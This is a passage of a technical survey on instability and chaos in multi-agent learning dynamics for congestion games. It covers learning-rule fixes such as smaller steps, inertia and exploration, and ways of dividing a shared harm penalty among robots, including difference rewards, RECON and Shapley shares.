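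They also proved that, for every uneven split, a cycle of exactly three rounds appears when a is large enough. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a map of this kind with a three-round cycle has cycles of every length. It is also chaotic in the sense that there is an uncountable set of starting shares where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

A typical population can behave predictably even when the map is chaotic in this sense. With b = 1/3 and a = 30, a population that starts evenly split soon falls into a three-round cycle, with about 99% of the agents on route 1 in one round and under 1% in each of the next two. This cycle makes the map chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition, but an observer could predict every jam. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows that if b is a fraction k/n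 in lowest terms, then for large enough a, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of n rounds.

At moderate values of a, two different cycles can exist at once, and the starting share determines which one the population joins. For b = 0.61, Chotibut and colleagues found pairs of cycles with different average costs. Two runs of the same warehouse could therefore end up with different amounts of harm.

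The instability does not depend much on the details of the model. Chotibut and colleagues extended the proof of chaos to any number of routes, to costs that rise with a power of the load, and to finite groups in which all agents start with the same probabilities. Two routes with identical costs remain the exception. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proved similar results for a much larger family of learning rules, and found that increasing the scale of costs destabilises a system just as a larger population does. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proved that chaos can also occur in a large and diverse population whose interests are strongly aligned, with losses for every individual. A mixture of agents therefore does not guarantee stability.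 Some changes to the learning rule do help, such as the gradual forgetting studied in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022).

For some learning rules, a loop gain below 2 does not guarantee that the group will settle. The gain calculation covers only small errors, and after a large disturbance the group may never return to equilibrium. In the 2021 work on the larger family of rules, a stable equilibrium can coexist with chaos. Similarly, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, found that when agents using multiplicative weights also respond to a slowly updated belief about the risk of an accident on one route, some starting points lead to the equilibrium and others to lasting cycles or chaos. Plain multiplicative weights on two routes with linear costs, by contrast, reaches the equilibrium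 from any mixed start when the gain is below the threshold.

### Why the average looks healthy

However much the share swings, its average over time converges to b. Chotibut and colleagues proved this for every value of a and every starting point with some agents on both routes. The log-odds change by −a(x − b) in each round and stay within fixed bounds, so the sum of the deviations x − b also stays within fixed bounds. Dividing that sum by the number of rounds gives an average deviation that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

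In the cycle at a = 10, each route carries half the traffic on average, as it does at equilibrium. The average cost of each route also looks right, but the harm is 50% too high.

Bielawski and colleagues (2026) state that any quantity that depends linearly on the share averages out to its equilibrium value. A convex quantity, such as harm that grows with the square of the load, averages out to at least its equilibrium value and usually more. An engineer should therefore average the harm itself, or track how much the load varies from round to round.

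The average load exactly matches the equilibrium load only when costs are linear. When costs rise with a higher power of the load, the average share can differ from the equilibrium share, but Chotibut and colleagues showed that the average costs of the two routes still become equal. In the running example, the total activity of the 25 agents that keep stopping and starting averages 12.5 instead of 10, because activity cannot fall below zero.

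### The regret objection

This seems to conflict with established theorems about regret. An agent's regret is the difference between the penalty it has incurred and the penalty it would have incurred by sticking to the best single choice throughout. The theorems guarantee that when every agent's average regret is small, a congestion game's average total penalty is close to that of its worst equilibrium. The two-route model's only equilibrium is optimal, and multiplicative weights is a standard low-regret rule, so agents using it should end up with nearly the lowest possible harm.

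Chotibut and colleagues reply that the rule has low regret only if its steps shrink over time or are small enough to begin with. They proved that with a constant step, average regret tends to N times the variance of x whenever that variance converges. At a = 10, each agent's average loss is about 0.376N per round. An agent that always stayed on one route, whichever it was, would average 0.25N, a third less. The low-regret theorems are correct but do not apply to these agents, whose steps neither shrink nor start small enough.

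The obvious response is to shrink the steps over time. If the learning rate in round n is 1/√n, a common choice, then a is roughly
N/√n. With an even split, a stays above 8 until about round N²/64, which is more than 15,000 rounds for a thousand agents and about 1.6 million for ten thousand. If the population also grows, the system may never settle. In the even case, a stays above 8 as long as the population stays above 8√n, which is 800 agents at round 10,000 and 8,000 at round one million.

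Theorists usually avoid these long waits by rescaling costs so that the worst possible cost is 1. Chotibut and colleagues object that regret is then small only relative to the worst possible traffic jam, with every driver in New York on the same road. They also doubt that endlessly shrinking steps describe real learners, since an agent with a tiny step hardly learns.

This reply is less convincing for the two-route model. With an even split, the worst possible cost is twice the equilibrium cost, however many agents there are. If each agent divides its step by the worst possible cost, regret becomes small relative to the equilibrium cost after a number of rounds that does not depend on N. The reply is more convincing when there are more routes and steeper costs. According to Piliouras and colleagues, with m routes and costs that rise with the pth power of the load, the step must shrink in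 proportion to 1/m^p, and the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to m^(2p). With ten routes and p = 4, m^(2p) is 100 million.

Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that a good constant step exists for two identical routes, the one that makes the loop gain 1. They argue that independent agents could not find it, because they would need to know the size of the population and how steeply costs rise. That argument is reasonable for drivers in a city, but the designer of a robot fleet has more information, since one organisation sets λ, chooses the learning rate and can count the robots. The designer may still not know how steeply the harm rises, and the margin for error can be small. A fleet tuned to a loop gain of 1 reaches the limit of 2 when it doubles in size if costs are linear, but when it grows by only 19% if costs rise with the fourth power of the load.

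## Which changes to the learning rule stop the oscillation?

In the running example (v = 10, λ = 1, η = 0.1), 25 agents have a loop gain of 2.5 and end up stopping and starting together. The designer could bring the gain below the limit of 2 by lowering the penalty rate λ, but the group would then settle at a higher total. Changing how the agents learn can stop the swings without moving the equilibrium.

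### Smaller steps

The loop gain is ηλN, so setting η to g/(λN) gives a gain of g. With 25 agents, the total settles for any step below 0.08. A step of 0.04 gives a gain of 1 and takes the total from 8 to 10 in one round. A step of 0.02 moves the total more slowly, through 8, 9, 9.5 and 9.75, but the total still settles if the penalty arrives a round late.

Small steps make a small group slow to correct errors. If 20 of the 25 robots are charging, the other five, with a step of 0.04, correct only a fifth of the error per round. Small steps may also be unrealistic for drivers, since Bielawski and colleagues (2022) note that experiments with people often find very strong reactions to payoffs.

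Agents might instead adjust their own step sizes. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests this in the two-route model. Each agent tracks the average cost difference between the routes, weighting each round by the learning rate it used. Agents take smaller steps when the difference is large, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when it is near zero, to encourage exploration. Large populations still become chaotic. The average costs of the two routes even out however large the swings are, so the tracked difference tends to zero and the learning rate climbs to its maximum. An incentive that changes sign every round would probably be a better warning of instability.

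### Two versions of multiplicative weights

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* compares the exponential and linear versions of a learning rule, which researchers often treat as interchangeable. The exponential version, used in the two-route model, multiplies the probability of a route with cost C by (1 − ε)^C. The linear version multiplies it by 1 − εC, which is nearly the same for small ε.

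In the paper's first example, two agents choose between two routes, each with a cost equal to half its load, and ε = 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995. Under the exponential version, two agents that start with the same probabilities almost always end up in the same two-round cycle as the large population at a = 10. With costs of 0.25 and 0.35 times the load and a larger step, the exponential version becomes chaotic. The linear version settles in both examples.

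The paper proves that, in every congestion game with any number of agents, the linear version lowers the expected value of Rosenthal's sum each round until the agents' route probabilities stop changing. These probabilities reach a Nash equilibrium if the possible stopping points are isolated and every agent starts with some chance of taking each route. The proof requires ε to be below 1 divided by the largest possible cost, so that 1 − εC stays positive.

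The permitted step therefore shrinks as costs grow. If a route's cost equals its load, 25 agents must keep ε below 0.04, and doubling the penalty rate halves that limit. With two identical routes of this kind and agents that start alike, the restriction on ε keeps the loop gain below 1 for any N. So the linear version is another way to take smaller steps, with the limit built into the formula.

The exponential version's failures may be less general than the other version's success, because the examples of failure depend on both agents starting with the same probabilities. The paper leaves open whether other starting points also produce lasting swings.

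### Taking turns

In a finite potential game, agents that revise one at a time must reach a Nash equilibrium, because every improving move raises the potential Φ. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest values of Φ, and d the smallest rise that any improving move produces. Because there are finitely many possible moves, d is above zero, and the group can make at most D/d moves. In the two-robot table, Φ runs from 6 to 8 and the smallest gain is 1, so the robots stop after at most two moves.

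In the running example, each agent that takes a turn with η = 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining error. After all 25 agents have taken a turn, about 7% of the error remains and the total has gone from 8 to 9.86. An agent that moves straight to its best reply removes the whole error in one turn.

Turn-taking works even if no robot knows N or how steeply the harm rises. But it needs a schedule, and a robot that breaks down during its turn can hold up the rest. It is also slow, since a full pass takes 25 turns, and in large games D/d can be enormous. Late penalties are still a problem, because with a gain of 0.1 per turn, the swings return if the penalty arrives more than 15 turns late.

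### Updating at random

Agents don't need a schedule if each one updates independently with probability q in each round. On average, qN agents then update, so the average loop gain is qηλN. With q = 0.4, the average gain for the 25 agents is 1. If nine happen to update in the first round and twelve in the second, the total goes from 8 to 9.8 and then to 10.04.

The number of agents updating varies by chance, which also affects stability. As long as no agent's level hits zero, the mean squared error shrinks if

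qηλN + ηλ(1 − q) < 2.

The second term, which accounts for the chance variation, is only 0.06 here, and the mean squared error falls to 6% of its previous value each round. The term matters more when individual steps are large.

Random updating also helps agents that cannot make small corrections. If the two robots that keep switching radio channels together each switch with probability 1/2, there is an even chance in every round that exactly one switches and the conflict ends. The conflict then lasts two rounds on average instead of forever.

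The agents' random draws must be independent. If all 25 robots run the same software from the same random seed, they update in the same rounds with a gain of 2.5 each time, and the swings grow as before, but with pauses. Private random numbers also matter for agents built on language models. A suitable q also depends on N, and with q = 0.4 each agent skips updating in 60% of rounds, even when a quick response would help.

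### Inertia and memory

Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, combined random updating with memory. In ordinary fictitious play, an agent records how often each of the others has chosen each action and plays its best reply to those frequencies. That is impractical in a large group. In the joint version, the agent keeps one number for each of its own actions, the average payoff V it would have earned by always taking that action while the others behaved as they did. If U is what the action would have earned in the latest round, the agent updates the average after t earlier rounds to

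(tV + U)/(t + 1).

The agent repeats its last action if that action still has the highest average. Otherwise, it switches to the best action with probability q and repeats its last action with probability 1 − q. This reluctance to switch is called inertia. To compute U under a harm penalty, the agent must be able to work out how much harm the group would have caused if the agent had acted differently.

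Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, proved that this rule reaches a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any finite potential game where no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. The proof is simplest when memory fades. There is always some chance that every agent repeats its action until recent rounds dominate its memory. If the joint choice is not an equilibrium, at least one agent then has a better action, and there is some chance that exactly one such agent switches, which raises Φ. A finite number of these steps leads to an equilibrium, where the agents stay. The chance of completing the steps within a fixed number of rounds never falls below some positive number, so the group eventually reaches an equilibrium.

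Memory without inertia is not enough to stop the oscillation. The two radio robots have identical histories, so they calculate identical averages and choose the same channel in every round if they break ties the same way. *A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* (2014) describes a related problem in which sensors that responded only to the previous round often cycled between actions. The paper uses the joint rule with inertia instead. According to Swenson (2016), rules of this family still converge when agents can communicate only with certain neighbours.

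The guarantee gives little information about how fast play converges. Marden notes that the convergence time suggested by the proof grows exponentially with the size of the game, although the simulations converged much faster. In one simulation, 100 drivers chose among ten parallel roads, with q = 0.5 and a weight of 0.03 on the newest day. Traffic fluctuated at first, then settled within the 200 days simulated. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) constructs games in which ordinary fictitious play converges slowly because it follows a long spiral through the payoff table. With two agents, ordinary and joint fictitious play are the same rule, so joint fictitious play without inertia is just as slow in these games.

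In the running example, memory works like a step size that shrinks over time. Suppose each of the 25 agents plays its best reply to the average of the others' past totals, with no inertia. The loop gain would be 25 without memory, but averaging over t rounds reduces it to 25/t, which is below 2 from the thirteenth round on. The total starts at 8, jumps to 58, stays at 0 for five rounds and then swings less and less. By the nineteenth round it is within 0.1 of 10.

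No agent needed to know N, but harm reached 1,682 in the second round, compared with 50 at equilibrium. Inertia reduces that surge. With q = 0.1, only two or three agents would make the first jump, and the total would rise to about 13.

A long memory also responds slowly to change, since after 1,000 rounds a new round makes up only 0.1% of the average. Giving the newest round a fixed weight w avoids this but makes the gain 25w. The designer must then keep w below 0.08, and again needs to know N to set that limit.

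Agents that smooth only part of what they respond to can still oscillate. In the model of Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), agents smooth their belief about accident risk but not the traffic costs, and they show kinds of cycles that plain multiplicative weights does not produce.

### Randomness in choice

An agent that always picks its best action may switch actions abruptly after a small change in payoffs. Smoothed Q-learning makes the switch gradual. The agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's payoff, moves it a fraction w of the way towards the latest payoff, and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). A higher exploration rate T spreads the agent's choices more evenly. Researchers call this way of choosing entropy regularisation, because the agent acts as if it earned a bonus of T times the entropy, or spread, of its choice probabilities.

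*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the agents settle in any game if they explore enough. Let δ be the largest change one agent can make to the payoff of another agent's action by switching its own. If every agent's exploration rate T is above δ(N − 1), where N is the number of agents, the group converges to a single quantal response equilibrium, a resting point where each agent's action probabilities are a smoothed reply to everyone else's.

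The resting point can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose 25 robots each choose whether to enter a corridor for a reward of 10, and n robots in the corridor cause a harm of n²/2, with λ = 1. At a Nash equilibrium, ten robots enter and the harm is 50. Under a marginal-harm charge, δ is 1, so the theorem requires T above 24. With T at about 24, each robot enters with probability 0.48 and the mean harm is about 75. Under the full shared penalty, δ is 24.5, so the theorem requires T above 588. At that level, each robot enters with probability close to 0.5 and the mean harm is 81. Both charges give the robots the same incentives, so an exploration rate that works under one also works under the other. The theorem's condition is sufficient, but it can require far more exploration than the robots need.

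Hussain and colleagues also proved that any positive T is enough when the potential is concave. This result rarely applies to a finite group of agents choosing among discrete actions, because the expected potential is linear in each agent's own probabilities and so can be concave only if no agent affects another's incentives. Other potential games can also settle at any positive T, but they may have several resting points.

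These proofs use continuous time, so they leave out overshoot. In separate rounds, suppose the 25 robots start alike and learn from expected payoffs. If p is their probability of entering at the resting point, small common swings die out when

24·w·p(1 − p)/T < 2 − w.

With w = 1, T must be about 6 to stop the oscillation. With w = 0.1, a T of just over 0.3 is enough, and the mean harm is only about 53. Lowering w therefore lets a designer use much less exploration and introduce much less bias.

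The gradual forgetting that Bielawski and colleagues studied has a similar effect on choices, but mainly makes the swings predictable. With two identical routes, forgetting everything except the last round lowers the stability threshold for a from 8 to 4. If the equilibrium share is 0.4 and each round halves the effect of earlier rounds, large values of a lead to a two-round cycle instead of chaos, so the group still doesn't settle.

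Agents can converge with less exploration when harm is local. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied agents that interact in pairs on a network, and found that the exploration rate T sufficient for convergence depends on the largest number of neighbours any agent has. On a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the same T works for a group of any size. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives each agent its own condition, so weakly connected agents may explore less. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) extends the approach to random networks, where many agents can converge with little exploration if each has few links. These results help little when every robot uses the same corridor.

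In 35 randomly generated games, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras found that the agents' total payoff generally fell as exploration rose. They also proved that, in some games, agents that keep cycling earn at least as much in total as they would at equilibrium, provided their average regret approaches zero. This is a reasonable argument against forcing every group to settle, but it does not apply to the constant-step cycles in the two-route model, where regret persists and the harm is above its minimum.

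### When some agents keep the old rule

When agents in the running example have different steps, the loop gain is λ times the sum of those steps. If m of the 25 agents keep a step of 0.1 while the rest use 0.04, the gain is 1 + 0.06m, so the group still settles with up to 16 agents at 0.1. The average gain is the same if the rest also keep a step of 0.1 but update with probability 0.4. If one agent jumps straight to its best reply while the other 24 use 0.04, the gain rises to 1.96. A second such agent raises it to 2.92, which is too high for the group to settle.

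Chotibut and colleagues also modelled a population choosing between two routes, in which two groups have different learning rates. With an even split and both groups near 50%, the limit of 8 applies to the average of the groups' values of a, weighted by group size. If half the population has a value of 4, the other half can go up to 12. The average load in these mixtures also tends to its equilibrium value, whether or not the population settles.

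In the linear version of multiplicative weights, each agent can have its own learning rate, but the proof requires every agent's rate to stay within the limit. Similarly, Marden's proof requires every agent to have some inertia, though it may be enough for only some agents to have it. In the radio example, the conflict still ends after two rounds on average if one robot always switches and the other switches with probability 1/2.

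If agents jump straight to their best replies, turn-taking fails if even two of them regularly move in the same round. With a step of 0.1 instead, up to 19 agents can move in the same round without making the swings grow.

Exploration by some agents may not stop the others from oscillating. Suppose 10 of the 25 corridor robots stop exploring and choose whichever option would have been better in the last round, while the other 15 keep T at 24 with w = 1. The ten can then enter and leave together in alternate rounds, so the corridor holds about 18 robots in one round and 6 in the next.

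## Does it matter how the blame is divided among the agents?

Real learners have to estimate their incentives from the penalties they receive, and the way the designer divides the harm affects how noisy those estimates are. Some divisions also change the incentives themselves, and a few leave the agents with no common function to improve.

### Whose behaviour changed the penalty?

Suppose ten agents with v = 1, λ = 0.1 and levels near 1 each vary their level slightly and at random to find out which levels work best. Under the full shared penalty, a small change in any agent's level changes every agent's charge by the same amount. Only a tenth of the variance in an agent's charge therefore comes from its own behaviour, and an agent whose charge has just fallen can't tell whether it caused the fall. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Kuba, Wen and colleagues proved in *Settling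 the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) that the extra noise from other agents can grow in proportion to their number.

The standard remedy is a difference reward, which gives an agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. For a harm penalty, a difference reward amounts to the marginal-harm charge. In the ten-agent example, this charge raises the share of the variance due to an agent's own behaviour from 10% to about 92%.

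Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 agents that each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors produces a value of x·exp(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors and low when the bar is nearly empty or badly overcrowded. One set of agents was rewarded with the full weekly total, a second with difference rewards, and a third with an equal share of what their own night produced.

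When all seven nights counted equally, agents rewarded with the full total took 6,500 weeks to converge, more than 30 times as long as agents given difference rewards. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the agents given difference rewards. Agents rewarded with equal shares did worst, and their results deteriorated over time. At week 2,000 of a typical run, they were spread evenly across the week, which overcrowded every night and produced a total of 3.25. The agents given difference rewards reached 13.05, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

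### Less noise, the same overshoot

Difference rewards speed up learning without changing what the agents learn to do. In the earlier corridor example, each of the 25 robots earns 10 if it enters, n robots inside cause a harm of n²/2, and λ is 1. Nine robots are already inside, and a tenth enters with probability 1/2. Under the full penalty, the tenth robot gets 10 − 50 = −40 if it enters and −40.5 if it takes the detour, so entering is better by 0.5.

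A policy gradient learner estimates that 0.5 from one try at a time. It divides its payoff by the probability of the action it took, and reverses the sign if the action was the detour. The estimates depend heavily on what the designer subtracts from the payoff first:

| Payoff used | Estimate after entering | Estimate after the detour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shared penalty | −80 | 81 | 0.5 |
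| Marginal-harm charge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full penalty, minus the robot's average payoff over both actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages agree because the subtracted amount, K, does not depend on what the robot does. If the robot enters with probability p, subtracting K changes its estimate by −K/p when it enters and by K/(1 − p) when it does not. These changes cancel on average. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proved the same for agents that act over many steps, using the kind of comparison in the last row.

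That row looks perfect only because the robot chooses each action half the time. If it entered with probability 0.1, its estimates would be 4.5 after entering and about 0.06 after the detour. Kuba and colleagues showed that this comparison reduces the noise from other agents but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. They derived a different amount to subtract, which minimises the total noise and made training more stable in simulated combat and robot control.

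None of this raises the limit on overshoot, since both charges give the agents the same average incentive and therefore the same loop gain. Cleaner estimates do reduce the random variation of the total around its equilibrium, but they could also lead a designer to use larger steps, since noise is a common reason for keeping steps small. If each agent's estimate has an independent error of fixed size, raising the gain from 1 to 1.9 by using larger steps multiplies the variance of the total by 19.

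A difference reward also requires knowing how much harm would have occurred without the agent. Castellini and colleagues compared exact difference rewards with ones computed from a learned model of the team's reward. In a task where robots spread out over landmarks, agents trained with the exact rewards learned good policies at every team size, but those trained with the learned model fell short in larger teams. In a task where predators follow a moving prey, the learned model worked nearly as well as the exact rewards. A rival method that computes differences from a learned estimate of long-run value did worse in that task than independent learning, in teams of five and eight.

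### RECON step by step

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's RECON method divides the joint penalty so that each robot can plan alone. Each robot first works out the best policy for its own task, ignoring side effects. A central monitor, which has a model of the harm, then computes the joint penalty for the robots' combined behaviour. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, a second central component divides it into individual penalties. The robots then plan again, giving the task strict priority over reducing harm, so the method needs no penalty rate λ to trade one off against the other.

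RECON divides the penalty by comparing the current joint state with its "counterfactual neighbours". For a given robot, these are reachable states that differ only in harm-related features the robot controls. In the warehouse, the comparison changes the size of the shelf a robot carries but not the robot's location, because changing both would mix up their effects.

Let R be the current joint penalty, R_i the lowest joint penalty among robot i's neighbours, and R* the largest joint penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RECON first computes

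b_i = ½(R* + R − R_i),

and then charges robot i

B_i = R·b_i / Σ_j b_j.

The charges add up to the joint penalty, R. Suppose two robots carry large shelves through a corridor and a third carries a small one. The joint penalty is 0 with one large shelf, 8 with two, and 16 with three. Either robot with a large shelf could have brought the penalty down to 0 by carrying a small one, so b is ½(16 + 8) = 12 for each of them. The third robot could not have reduced the penalty, so its b is ½(16) = 8. Dividing the penalty of 8 in proportion to b gives charges of 3, 3 and 2.

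Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed the formula to penalise robots less if they are already doing what they can. It does so here, but the third robot still receives a quarter of the penalty for harm it did not cause. The R* term prevents negative penalties, but it also narrows the differences between robots, so a robot that could not have reduced the harm always receives at least half the penalty of the robot with the most blame.

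The simulations covered robots in a warehouse, in a shared kitchen, and underwater, where they can damage coral, with five layouts for each setting. RECON consistently led to lower joint penalties than difference rewards or a method that treats the other robots as part of the environment. With 25 robots, changing the policies of only some of them reduced the harm considerably. Dividing the penalty and replanning for 100 robots took about 12 minutes in the warehouse and 205 minutes in the kitchen.

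In a test with two real robots, on a map where they could not avoid harm entirely, RECON cut the share of harmful states from 40.33% to 10.33%, while difference rewards cut it only to 38.86%. This gap probably overstates the advantage of RECON's blame formula, because the RECON robots also used a learned model to extend their penalties to new situations, and the difference-reward robots apparently did not.

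### Penalties fitted to old behaviour

The learned model deals with a weakness that Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge. RECON computes blame for the robots' original joint policy, and those values don't measure harm under a different one. If every robot originally used the north corridor, only that corridor carries a penalty, so the robots may all replan through the south corridor and block it instead.

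Rustagi and Saisubramanian's fix is to train a model that predicts a robot's penalty from features such as the size of its shelf and whether it is in a narrow corridor, so a penalty learned in the north corridor also applies in the south. Adding counterfactual states to the training data can make the predictions more accurate. They chose this over rerunning RECON after every policy change, which would take much more computation.

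The prediction still depends only on the robot's own state, so it can't reflect how many others have already left. If all the robots replan together, they may all avoid a corridor that one of them could have used harmlessly. Most of the experiments changed policies only for the half of the robots with the most blame, which makes that less likely. The robots also replanned only once, so the results don't show whether they would settle if they kept adjusting to each other.

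### Contests over a fixed total

Charges that add up to the joint penalty have a disadvantage that full and marginal-harm charges avoid. An agent can lower its own charge by raising someone else's, without reducing the harm at all. Suppose two agents each choose aisle A or aisle B, and the total harm is always 6. Agent 1 pays 4 if both choose the same aisle and 2 otherwise. Agent 2 pays the rest:

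| | Agent 2 in aisle A | Agent 2 in aisle B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 in aisle A** | 1 pays 4, 2 pays 2 | 1 pays 2, 2 pays 4 |
| **Agent 1 in aisle B** | 1 pays 2, 2 pays 4 | 1 pays 4, 2 pays 2 |

Suppose both agents start in aisle A. Agent 1 saves 2 by moving to B, and agent 2 saves 2 by following. Agent 1 then saves 2 by going back to A, and agent 2 saves 2 by following again. They have passed through all four joint choices and are back where they started. The four gains add up to 8, but in a game with a potential they would add up to zero.

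Taking turns doesn't help, since these agents are already taking turns. Under the full shared penalty, each would pay 6 whatever they did, and neither would have a reason to move. The way the charge is split creates the whole contest. (The example illustrates what can go wrong when shares must add up to a given total. It is not a result about RECON, which uses a different formula.)

### Shapley shares

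Some divisions collect exactly the total and still guarantee an equilibrium. The best known is the Shapley value. Imagine the agents arriving one at a time, with each paying for the harm it adds to that of the agents already there. An agent's Shapley share is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. In the corridor with two large shelves and a small one, the first large shelf to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 8, so each of those two robots pays 4 on average:

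| Charge | Each robot with a large shelf | Robot with the small shelf | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shared penalty | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Marginal-harm charge | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Equal split | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 |
| RECON | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley share | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, studied rules for dividing the cost of each resource, such as an aisle, among the agents that choose to use it. They proved that, if a rule must guarantee an equilibrium in which no agent randomises for every possible set of resources and options, it must be a Shapley value or a weighted Shapley value, possibly computed from a different cost function than the real one. If the charges must add up to the real cost, the rule must use the real cost function. Marginal-harm charges guarantee such an equilibrium because they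 are Shapley values of a different function.

All these rules produce a potential or something very close to one, which explains the paper's title. Splitting a resource's cost equally among its users is safe if the cost depends only on how many users there are, because the equal split is then the Shapley value, but the guarantee fails if the cost depends on who they are.

The two-aisle example fits this model if agent 1 causes a harm of 2 wherever it goes and agent 2 causes 4. The example's rule swaps their charges whenever they share an aisle. With Shapley shares, the charges would always be 2 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, so the contest would disappear.

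A guaranteed equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. In the running example, agent i's Shapley share of the harm S²/2 is x_i·S/2, and its net incentive is

v − (λ/2)(S + x_i).

Ten agents with v = 1 and λ = 0.1 then settle at a total of about 18.2 instead of 10 and cause 3.3 times the harm. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a related result for agents that share a benefit. When the shares must add up to the benefit, even the best equilibrium can produce only half of what is achievable.

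The designer can restore the total to 10 by raising λ to about 0.18. Shapley shares have a lower loop gain than the full penalty at λ = 0.1, but raising λ removes that advantage. In this example, the gain equals ηNv divided by the equilibrium total under all four rules: the full penalty, the marginal-harm charge, an equal split and Shapley shares. So once the designer has fixed the target total, none of these rules makes overshoot less likely than the others.

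Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. They generally require the harm for every possible group of agents, and 25 robots can form about 34 million groups. A marginal-harm charge needs only two of these harm figures. The theorem may also be stricter than a particular designer needs, because it requires an equilibrium in every game that could arise. A warehouse has a known layout, and other rules may work there.

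### How much of a game is a cycle?

Many games fall somewhere between a shared penalty and the aisle contest, with both a potential part and a harmonic, or cycling, part in Candogan and colleagues' decomposition. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turned the sizes of the two parts into a score between 0 and 1:

potentialness = P/(P + C).

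P is the size of the potential part, the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all possible moves. C is the size of the cycling part, calculated the same way. A game with an exact potential scores 1.

The aisle contest scores 0 because every step round the circle gains the same amount. For the robot with a wide load, subtracting the cycling part, 0.5, from each step leaves a potential part of 1.5, −2.5, 2.5 and −1.5. P is therefore about 4.12 and C is 1, which gives a score of about 0.80.

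Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size and ran an algorithm closely related to multiplicative weights on samples of them. The algorithm rarely converged in games scoring below 0.4 and usually converged in those scoring above 0.6. The aisle contest shows a similar pattern if agent 1 also earns a bonus for using aisle A. The agents keep chasing each other when the bonus is below 2, but when it is above 2, agent 1 stays in A and agent 2 joins it. At a bonus of 2, the game's score is about 0.41.

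Potentialness only roughly predicts how often an individual game converges, since games with similar scores varied widely. Random games also score lower on average as agents or actions are added, but this may not apply to a warehouse, where the penalty gives the game much more structure. Computing the score for a large fleet would also be impractical. The required matrix has more than ten million entries for four agents with five actions each, and about 10^17 for 25 robots with two routes each.

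Agents that take large steps can also oscillate in a game with a high potentialness score. The two robots that keep switching radio channels together, for example, are playing a game with a potentialness of 1.

### Learning from a nearby potential game

A designer who controls only the penalty can avoid contests over blame by penalizing each agent for the full harm or its marginal harm. This is not enough when the agents' task rewards conflict, as with the wide load. Two methods from 2026 handle such games by training the agents on a substitute reward that does have a potential.

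*NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) searches for a single function that all the agents can maximise together, so that no agent can then increase its own real reward by changing its behaviour alone. The method tries two slightly different versions of the function at a time. For each version, it trains the agents as a team to maximise the function, then retrains each agent separately to maximise its own real reward while the others' behaviour stays fixed. It measures the difference between each agent's real gain from this retraining and the change in the common function, then adjusts the function to reduce the largest difference.

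Once the agents have settled, none of them can raise the common function by deviating alone. Any real gain from deviating is therefore no larger than the mismatch, so if no mismatch exceeds α, no agent can gain more than α. The function only has to be accurate around the point where the agents settle, so the method can be used even for pure contests, which have no potential. In the aisle contest, for example, the function could be one that peaks where both agents choose each aisle half the time.

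Kalanther and colleagues tested NePPO on a game in which six agents chase each other or collect food. After training, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone was 11.14 with NePPO, 23.90 when each agent trained on its own reward, and 51.78 when all trained on the sum of their rewards. In three of six small two-player games, agents training on their own rewards never settled, while NePPO left a possible gain of at most 0.052. The results are encouraging, but Kalanther and colleagues have not proved that NePPO's training converges. An equilibrium of the real game may also be harmful, so NePPO does not replace a well-chosen penalty.

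*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) gives an algorithm that constructs the substitute reward directly. The algorithm draws an arrow from one joint choice to another wherever a single agent could make that change alone without becoming worse off. It merges joint choices that lie on the same cycle of arrows, then gives each merged group a value high enough to reflect every gain that leads into it. Every agent receives that value as its reward.

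They applied this to 1,000 random games with two players and ten actions each. With the substitute rewards, 96.6% of the games converged, compared with 8.6% in the same time with the original rewards. For three players with four actions each, 90.6% converged, compared with 11.8%. The agents' average real reward was slightly lower at the end, at 0.76 instead of 0.79 in the two-player games and 0.68 instead of 0.69 in the three-player games. The simulations approximated continuous learning with very small steps, so they did not test for overshoot. The algorithm also has to list every joint choice, which is infeasible for 25 robots with ten options each.

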